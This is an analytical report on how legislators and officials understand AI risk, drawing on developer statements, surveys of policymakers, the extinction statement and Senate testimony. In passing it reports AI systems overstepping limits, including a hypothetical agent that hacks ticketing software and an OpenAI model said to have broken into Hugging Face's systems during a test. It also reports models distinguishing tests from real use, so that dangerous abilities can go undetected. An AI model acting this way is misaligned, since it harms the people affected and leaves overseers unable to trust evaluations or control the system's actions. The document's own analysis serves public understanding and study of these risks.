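# How policymakers understand AI risk, and what it does to political support for regulation

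## What AI developers say they are building, and what policymakers have to judge

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say they want their systems to stay under human control and to benefit people. Several of their leaders have also signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Policymakers (elected legislators and their staff, ministers and government officials) have to judge how seriously to take both statements, and whether either calls for a law.

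Policymakers have to judge AI risks with little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by scientists with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

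### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, unlike a system that only analyzes X-rays. Models that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer do, because newer ones are more capable.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but there is no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, requires only that the system match humans at most cognitive tasks. When Field (2025) questioned specialists for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*,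 AGI meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. A system that could do such research but not most paid jobs would meet Field's definition but not OpenAI's. A minister who hears that AGI is two years away therefore learns little without knowing which definition is meant.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Since September 2026 the US administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", so an American official who talks about regulating superintelligence may mean today's chatbots.

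Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In an example of misalignment from Dragan and colleagues, someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and the system hacks into the ticketing software to take seats that other people already hold. The system has done what the customer asked, but in a way the customer would never have wanted. Such errors are easy to correct while people can recognise them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a chess analogy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) to explain why that may not last. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. People who supervise a system more capable than themselves are in the novice's position.

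People who work on alignment worry most about loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines it as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, describes passive and active forms. In the passive form, people stop supervising because the system's decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust automation too much, or because competitors who supervise less are pulling ahead. In the active form, the system undermines control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned.

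Even specialists define loss of control differently. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared existing definitions and found that some include failures already happening in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Two officials can therefore agree that loss of control is a serious risk but mean very different things by it.

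### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's mission, according to its Charter, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the company says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the mission in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

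Anthropic says in *Making AI systems you can rely on* that it aims to build AI that is "reliable, interpretable, and steerable". It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose, and its purpose refers to "the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind describes itself as building AI "safely and responsibly" and working to ensure that it benefits everyone. Meta adopted similar language later. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence to everyone" in *Personal Superintelligence* and added that the company would have to be rigorous about new safety risks. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he listed "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence" among the company's concerns.

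These aims sound alike but are not quite the same. Zuckerberg rejects the idea that engineers could align a single benevolent superintelligence with everybody's values, since people's values conflict. Meta wants each AI agent to share its own user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and expects safety to come from many agents checking one another. In OpenAI's post, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Meta's arrangement might not address that problem. When both companies promise control, they are promising different things, so a legislator has to ask who would have control in each case.

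The warning is a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world; Microsoft's chief technology officer; professors at Chinese universities; and one sitting member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers verified names by email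 or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence commits its signatories to fairly little. It gives no probability or date, does not say how extinction would happen, and proposes no law. Extinction risk is also narrower than catastrophic risk, which covers mass harm of any kind. The Center wanted the statement short so that people who found it hard to voice such concerns could sign it. The brevity probably helped attract signatories, and it also lets policymakers sign or express agreement without committing to anything specific.

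Some developers rank AI with nuclear war as a risk but build it anyway. Zuckerberg criticizes rival laboratories on similar grounds, writing that it is hard to see why anyone who expects AI to end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that serious safety research needs the most capable models, because some of the worst problems may appear only in them. OpenAI similarly argues in its Charter that a company has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. These arguments are coherent, and the companies may well mean them. But they also justify exactly what the companies would want to do for commercial reasons, so policymakers cannot conclude much from the statements alone.

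### Three claims inside one assurance

When a company tells a committee that it is building safe and beneficial AI, the phrase can carry three separate claims:

1. The developers intend to build systems that people can control and that do good.
2. They know how to build such systems.
3. If a system failed the test, someone would stop the project.

Mission statements are weak evidence that AI developers want to build controllable systems, since a careless company would publish much the same words. Developers' warnings about AI don't contradict these statements, because a person can sincerely want a controllable system and sincerely fear that the result will be something else.

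The companies' own publications are frank about the second claim. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" so that they dependably help people, tell the truth and avoid doing harm. It set out three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic did not claim to know which is true, and warned that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

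That was more than three years ago, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The companies still do not describe the problem as solved. Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2025 of "the many challenges that remain open". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls alignment "a hard research problem". In April 2026, Altman expected periods in which AI developers, governments and international agencies would have to make sure that serious alignment problems were sufficiently solved "before proceeding further".

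Meta comes closest to a confident answer. Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, those agents will already be aligned with individuals' interests. Mass use does expose many faults, but only those that users can see. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Popularity is also poor evidence about a system that improves itself inside a laboratory. Zuckerberg treats that case separately, relying on watching the system closely and keeping most computing power working towards people's own goals.

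The third claim matters most if the second is false. OpenAI's Charter makes a promise that seems relevant to it. If a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise does not cover what OpenAI would do if its own system turned out to be unsafe, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies. The five principles that Altman published in 2026 do not repeat the promise.

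The person who runs a project is mostly the one who could stop it. Zuckerberg writes that the chief executives of all frontier laboratories "currently have extensive authority over model releases", and says that Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and to review each release against them. That is a real check, but it applies only to releases, and Zuckerberg's essay describes the most dangerous scenario as one in which a laboratory trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

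AI companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Six weeks is a meaningful sacrifice in a fierce commercial race, and the delay is evidence against the view that no company would ever slow down. But Anthropic itself decided whether to delay and for how long. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements.

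García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one British parliamentarian, after a briefing on the risks, replied that if a company were developing a system that posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". This is a single anecdote, and García Martínez works for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but it shows how the three claims can be run together. The reply assumes the first claim, that directors want a safe product, and moves straight to the third. It skips the second, although a board can stop a dangerous system only if somebody can tell the directors that it is dangerous, and the developers say that the science for this is unfinished. Anyone who overlooks that question will think the company's good intentions and ordinary governance are enough, and will see little need for a statute.

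A legislator who doubts the second claim may still oppose a law. They might think that the developers do not know how to control superintelligence but that a regulator would know even less, or that a national law would only move the work abroad. These are arguments about whether regulation would help, which is a different question from whether there is a problem for it to solve.

### From hearing of a risk to voting on it

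Surveys and news reports often describe politicians as "waking up" to AI risk. The phrase can mean having heard of a risk, understanding it, worrying about it, taking a public position, or voting. Each of these can change without the next one changing.

Even specialists may have heard of the alignment problem without understanding it. Field surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in AI, most of them academic researchers, and a third had either never heard of the problem or only heard of it. Specialists can also worry about catastrophic risks without understanding this problem, which underlies much of the concern. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least one in ten must have agreed while knowing next to nothing about alignment. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If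 the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, because the two figures add up to 120%. A poll with only one of these questions would have made the profession look either worried or relaxed.

Field's least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research, and Field concludes that better explanation should come first. That may be right, but the causation could run the other way, with people reading about a risk because they already worry about it. Only about one in ten people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme. More knowledge could also make someone less worried, for example if they had pictured a conscious, malevolent machine and learned that nobody's argument for AI risk depends on one.

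Politicians can be worried about AI without saying so, because speaking out carries political risk. The head of Britain's Security Service, Sir Ken McCallum, raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control in October 2025, but was careful to add that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", which a minister could say whether very worried or barely worried. Politeness can also make politicians seem more worried than they are. García Martínez found that parliamentarians hardly ever tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, and so counted only what they did afterwards. About one in three of those who met ControlAI put their names to its campaign.

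A member who adds their name to a campaign may never get to vote on the issue, because a vote needs a bill, time on the floor and usually the party's permission. A member can also vote for an AI bill out of party loyalty, or because of a clause on fraud, without thinking about extinction. In Britain, for example, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election, and the government reaffirmed the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". The government had still not published any such legislation when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026, so members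 of either house who supported the promise had not had a bill to vote for.

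## What surveys show policymakers know and believe about AI risk

Most questions in surveys of policymakers are about jobs, surveillance or which level of government should regulate AI. Far fewer are about loss of control. The most direct questions about it were in a 2026 survey of 111 American national security specialists, few of whom had worked in Congress. Surveys therefore provide decent evidence on whether officials feel informed about AI, some on which harms they expect, and very little on whether elected legislators believe the warning that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed.

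### Whether policymakers feel informed

The largest survey, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered elected members of county, municipal and township governments in the United States. It ran in May and June 2022 and again a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Several of the researchers work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls American officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents and collected 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second. Participation was voluntary, so officials interested in technology may have been more likely to respond.

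More than half of the local officials surveyed (52% or 54%; Hatz and colleagues give both figures) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while about 30% did. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to learn about AI.

Between 3 and 31 May 2023, shortly after the British government published a white paper on regulating AI, YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 MPs online for Appraise, an AI policy network. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, while 44% were optimistic about it. At least one in five were therefore optimistic without feeling that they understood those effects.

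MPs had even less confidence in the regulators. The government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, but only 6% of MPs thought these had the necessary skills, according to *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*, an article on the technology news site UKTN. The article described Labour MPs as even more sceptical than Conservatives, at 6% against 7%. In a sample that mirrored the Commons, that is about two Labour MPs and four Conservatives, too few to show a difference between the parties. The figure also doesn't show what MPs wanted instead. Some may have wanted a new regulator and others less regulation.

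These answers are now out of date. Fieldwork ended the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI, so most of the MPs probably answered before it came out. The July 2024 general election then replaced about half the House of Commons.

Many of the Ohio state legislators polled in March 2026 were undecided about where AI should be used. The Gongwer-Werth poll, a recurring anonymous survey of the state's General Assembly, received replies from 40 of 132 members. Most respondents use AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Yet 38% were undecided on whether government should use it more, and 39% on whether students should use it for schoolwork. Only one respondent (3%) thought people should avoid AI.

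People judge their own knowledge badly, so policymakers who feel informed about AI risk may not be. An MP who has read one confident article may feel better prepared than a colleague who has read ten papers and learned mainly how much is uncertain. A third of Field's specialists knew next to nothing about the alignment problem, and there is no reason to expect MPs or township trustees to know more.

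### Expected harms and the shift towards regulation

Hatz and colleagues listed 17 things that AI might affect between 2025 and 2050 and asked each official to rate ten, chosen at random. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% weaker data security. Just over half thought that AI would weaken American democracy. Officials were more hopeful about transport and about innovation, which 62% expected to increase. In their own communities, 48% expected job losses and 17% expected job gains.

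The list did not include loss of control or extinction. The closest item was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely, while about a quarter said they did not know. The survey is good evidence that local officials expected AI to do harm, but it cannot show whether they had heard of the dangers that worry alignment researchers or believed in them.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The raw figures suggest that Republicans moved further, but Hatz and colleagues could not confirm this statistically. Because they made many comparisons, they used a strict test to guard against chance results, which also made real differences easier to miss.

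Officials became keener on regulation between the waves, but their expectations about the 17 listed effects of AI did not change significantly. Nor did their support for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots. Perhaps ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of officials who had never thought about regulating it, or perhaps they had begun to worry about something that wasn't on the list. The second explanation is consistent with answers to a separate question about AI's overall effect up to the year 2100. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%, and the share expecting a positive one fell from 37% to 22%. But that question was also the outcome measure in an experiment, which makes the comparison between waves less reliable, and the answers do not show what officials had in mind.

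The two waves questioned different people, so they cannot show that any individual official changed their mind. Hatz and colleagues also acknowledge that events other than the release of ChatGPT may have influenced the results. Agreeing that government should regulate AI is also easier than agreeing on a specific rule. The survey's broadest policy, regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", had 72% support, but it could cover problems as different as faulty self-driving cars and biased hiring tools.

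By 2026, American legislators were also arguing about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation, compared with 28% of Republicans, who were more likely to prefer state regulation (40%). The published percentages exactly fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the contrast is based on 11 Democrats and 7 Republicans who wanted federal regulation.

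Congressional aides showed no such split. In a Capitol Pulse survey described in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% of aides in each party favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, and 37% of all aides wanted federal rules alone. IFS's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) presented this in February as a rare glimpse of what Washington's 12,000 aides think. If the survey option used the word "reasonable", that probably increased support, because few people object to a combination described that way. The Ohio answers that Axios lists do not include a combination.

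These results are weak evidence of how much risk policymakers perceive. A policymaker may want a single federal law because they fear a catastrophe, or because they want to spare companies fifty different sets of rules.

### What national security specialists expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, did ask about catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, gathered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It also hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in questions of this kind, also worked on the survey.

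IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, offering $150 for taking part, and roughly one in three people accepted. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government or still did, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of the respondents with government experience, 17%, or about 16 people, had worked in Congress as a member, an aide or an employee of a support agency. Of all respondents, 85% deal with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The respondents are current or former policymakers in the broad sense, but they are very different from typical legislators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already think AI is an important policy issue.

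Most respondents expect AGI soon. IST defined it as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is more demanding than OpenAI's definition. The median best guess was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. For superintelligence the median was 2038, although 20 people said AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. In written comments, several rejected both terms as unhelpful for policy or as marketing by AI companies.

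Some respondents found the forecasting format difficult. IST asked each for the dates by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The dates should come in that order, but 17 people gave inconsistent sets, for example with the 10% date later than the 50% date, and two more gave theirs in exactly reverse order. Where IST could not repair a set, it kept the best guess and discarded the other dates. Such errors by experienced specialists are a reason to treat their other probability estimates with some caution.

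IST also asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misreported this result in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which says "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". This turns the median probability into a share of respondents. If three people give probabilities of 10%, 33% and 80%, the median is 33%, but only one of them thinks the event more likely than not. An IST newsletter, Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes the report's lead author as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control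 within ten years. That is also wrong, since half of them put the chance at 33% or less. The quartiles imply that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought loss of control more likely than not, which is still a remarkable share for people with this background.

It is less clear what event respondents had in mind. IST's press release describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Yet most respondents put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 below 5%. Forty per cent put it at 5% or higher, and 26% at 10% or higher. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore have pictured a loss of control that kills far fewer than 10 million people, such as a rogue program that nobody can remove from the internet, or officials who gradually hand over decisions and cannot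 take them back. The spread of answers from 15% to 75% may partly reflect different ideas of what losing control means.

They also worried more about adversaries misusing AI than about humans losing control of it. When IST asked for the three greatest threats AI poses to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third at 39% with weaknesses in the security of AI systems themselves. These priorities are natural for people who spend their careers studying hostile states. A policymaker who shares them might back controls on who gets access to a powerful model, but would have less reason to ask whether its developer can control it.

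The biological findings were also misreported. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey. A third of them, about eight people, thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, and another 37% thought that it would within two or three years. Mauro reports that an outside expert at the launch event gave the figures as 70% for "already" and 33% for the next two to three years. These add up to more than 100% because the 70% is the total of both groups. The expert was struck by how far national security specialists agreed on the risk, compared with biologists who build such models, but much of that apparent agreement came from the mistake.

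Respondents harshly criticized their own profession's understanding of AI. Almost all said the national security sector underestimates the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Several complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and rely on AI companies to tell them what the technology can do. Others thought the sector overrates today's systems and underrates the difficulty of fitting them into military equipment. The respondents have a professional interest in being listened to more, but their opinions of their colleagues agree with what local officials and MPs said about themselves three years earlier.

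### What members of Congress say in public

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys about AGI, but they make many public statements. *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, used language models to try to cover all 535 members for a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with access to web search, looked up each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member takes AGI, how concerned they are about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drives their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member does not mention China or considers it irrelevant, and 100 meant that competition with China is the only motive for their position. Each final score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. The post then plotted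 these scores against an independent rating of each member's ideology.

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Roughly 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously at the start of 2026. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

But members who take AGI seriously draw different conclusions. The author describes six of the ten Republicans and one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, as caring mostly or only about beating China to it. Most of the other Democrats also voice concern about safety, as do a few Republicans such as Josh Hawley. A legislator who becomes convinced that AGI is close may therefore want to speed up its development. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone who hopes that awareness will lead to regulation.

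The author also argues that those who understand the technology fear it, citing three Democrats. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. Three examples cannot establish this claim unless we also know what other technically trained members say. Beyer may also have enrolled because he was already worried about AI.

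The method has acknowledged weaknesses. The scores are noisy, and the chart of concern about existential risk "looks mostly like noise", although most of the highest scorers were Democrats. A check of many quotes found at least one small error. One member, Jill Tokuda, made the list on very limited evidence. The list does include Lieu, whom a sound method should identify because he signed the 2023 extinction statement.

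Even perfect scores would measure only what members say. Silence is especially hard to interpret. The 151 members for whom Claude found no remarks may have no view, may keep their view to themselves, or may have made remarks that Claude missed. Members whose committees hold hearings on AI will produce quotes just by asking questions, which an aide may have written. Members also choose arguments that they expect to work, so a senator who privately fears loss of control might talk about China because colleagues in both parties listen to that.

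One reader of the study, who had recently started working in politics, warned that politicians can say they care about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws they can use as an excuse. The reader was describing what they had seen and gave no data. Voting records would be the obvious way to check the claim, but the study did not use them.

### How far the results can be compared

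| Source | Who | How many | How they came to be included | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | Elected local officials in the US, 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | Random samples, voluntary replies | Expected effects of AI, support for policies |
| Appraise | British MPs, May 2023 | 108 of 650 | A sample meant to mirror the Commons | Felt understanding, optimism, trust in regulators |
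| Axios | Ohio state legislators, March 2026 | 40 of 132 | Voluntary, anonymous replies | Use of AI, who should regulate |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security specialists, April to July 2026 | 111 of 350 invited | Professional networks and referrals | Forecasts of AGI, loss of control and catastrophe |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Members of Congress, to January 2026 | All, but 151 without substantial quotes | No selection | Public statements |

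Small samples are less of a problem in surveys of legislators than they look, because legislatures are themselves small. If the 108 MPs had been a random sample, the 23% who felt they understood AI would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For the 38% of undecided Ohio legislators, it would be about 13 points. Neither margin would change the overall picture much, but samples this small are nearly useless for comparing parties.

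Self-selection is a bigger problem, because no formula corrects for it. Legislators who ignore a questionnaire about AI are probably those who care least about it, so the true level of interest is likely to be lower than the polls suggest. IST's group was not a random sample, so a margin of error would be meaningless. Its median of 33% applies only to the 111 people in the group, and the median for the whole national security establishment could be well above or below that.

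The questions differ too much for the results to form a trend. The share of American local officials who felt adequately informed (30%) and the share of MPs who felt they understood AI's implications (23%) are not comparable measures of preparedness, because the officials were thinking about decisions in their own jobs and the MPs about the whole of society. The surveys also can't show whether alarm rose between 2023 and 2026, because the local officials surveyed in 2023 and the specialists surveyed in 2026 differ in almost every respect and were asked different questions.

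Surveys of congressional staff can also be mistaken for surveys of lawmakers. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* attributes the results of a survey of senior aides to "most lawmakers". Aides draft bills and advise members, so their opinions matter, but they do not vote. Some of the questions are about what aides expect to happen rather than what they think of AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (April 2026), 11% of aides thought that Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended. Aides could give the same answer whether or not they worry about superintelligence.

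Some published survey results are too thin or too careless to use. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% of aides in another Capitol Pulse survey would look to government before private industry to regulate AI. HillFaith calls this the average of 77% among Republican aides and 96% among Democratic aides, which is correct only if equal numbers from each party replied. It also gives 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger ones. Both are higher than the overall figure, which is impossible unless many aides gave no age. The exact percentages therefore mean little, though the majority is so large that the conclusion may well hold.

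The IST answers are the most recent on loss of control, but they may already be out of date. The survey closed on 15 July 2026. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also reported incidents within the next two weeks. IST's lead author was sure that these events would have influenced the answers. That is plausible, but the effect could have gone either way. Some specialists might have raised their estimates, while others might have been reassured that people noticed and stopped the systems.

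## How policymakers judge developers' assurances

Surveys rarely ask policymakers whether they believe AI developers, but hearings and interviews show how some of them decide. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he assured senators that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release and had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its latest model. He also warned that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he wrote of the "tremendous possibilities for humanity" of safe and beneficial AI.

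Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare". Altman responded by discussing jobs, and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies who was also a witness, told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but still did not mention extinction. A senator can therefore quote a warning word for word and think it is about something else, and the person who gave the warning may not correct them.

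### Trust

The British parliamentarian who told ControlAI that "the board will stop it" trusted the company's governance. García Martínez recommends asking people who say this whether boards always function perfectly to prevent harm. Most soon concede that boards don't, and become more willing to listen. The question may work in conversation, but it is a weak argument because regulators don't function perfectly either. It would be more useful to ask what the directors would have to see before they stopped a project, and who would show it to them.

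In 2023 Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, raised the question of how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI releases systems while they are still weak, so that people can get used to them and find their faults. Before releasing GPT-4, he said, the company had looked for harms and spent time "deciding also what the standards were going to be". Outside experts reviewed the model, but OpenAI chose the standard it had to meet. Coons didn't find out what that standard was, because he was running out of time and steered Altman back to a question about training methods.

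Marcus thought the companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and he objected that "missions drift". OpenAI had begun by promising to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but seven years later it was, in his view, largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman's answers that morning show that a true statement about a company's present conduct guarantees little about its future conduct. He told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that OpenAI did not have a business model based on advertising, but he replied "I wouldn't say never" when Cory Booker, a Democrat, asked whether it ever would.

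Republican senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was "paid enough for health insurance" and had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Having no equity removes one motive for misleading the Senate, but a chief executive may still want his company to lead the field. Marcus said Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Blumenthal, who had spoken to Altman privately, agreed that he cared "deeply and intensely".

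Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career as a prosecutor and state attorney general, wanted enforceable rules anyway. He warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and expertise. He was right not to treat Altman's sincerity as a substitute for enforcement, because an honest chief executive can be mistaken and may be succeeded by a less honest one.

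### Suspicion of hype

Some of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed thought that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. This suspicion is reasonable, because anyone who says their product might end civilisation is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may care more about the power than the danger.

García Martínez calls this a fair concern and gives two replies. Scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton give the same warning, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Current and former employees have also spoken out, some prepared to lose millions of dollars in equity, and several members of safety teams, particularly at OpenAI, resigned because they no longer trusted their employers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole alarm is a sales pitch, because a sceptical MP who ignored everything Altman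 and Amodei say would still have to explain why Hinton agrees with them. It does less to make the chief executives' own warnings credible.

It is easier to check for hype in a specific claim about what a model can do than in a forecast of extinction, which nobody can test in the same way beforehand. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a model called Mythos, saying that it was too good at hacking to release widely. House members at a roundtable that month openly worried about this, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the office of one of them, Rep. Dave Min. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but could not tell how much better it was at finding them in practice. So Anthropic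 had not invented the danger, but a legislator who assumed that Mythos was far better at every kind of hacking would have gone beyond the evidence.

Other policymakers dismiss warnings without suspecting anyone's motives. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the top Democrat on a House committee told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The lawmaker added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility.

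This rule is sensible for a busy politician, who hears many predictions of disaster and sees few of them come true. But a politician who follows it will reject extreme predictions without examining the reasons for them, even when the predictions are correct. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI partly because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study the subject at length. That is a fair way to divide the work in Congress, but until such a committee exists, this lawmaker's opinion of Coxon depends mostly on how Coxon sounds.

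### Suspicion of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the companies it should restrain. A large developer might exaggerate a danger to get rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025.

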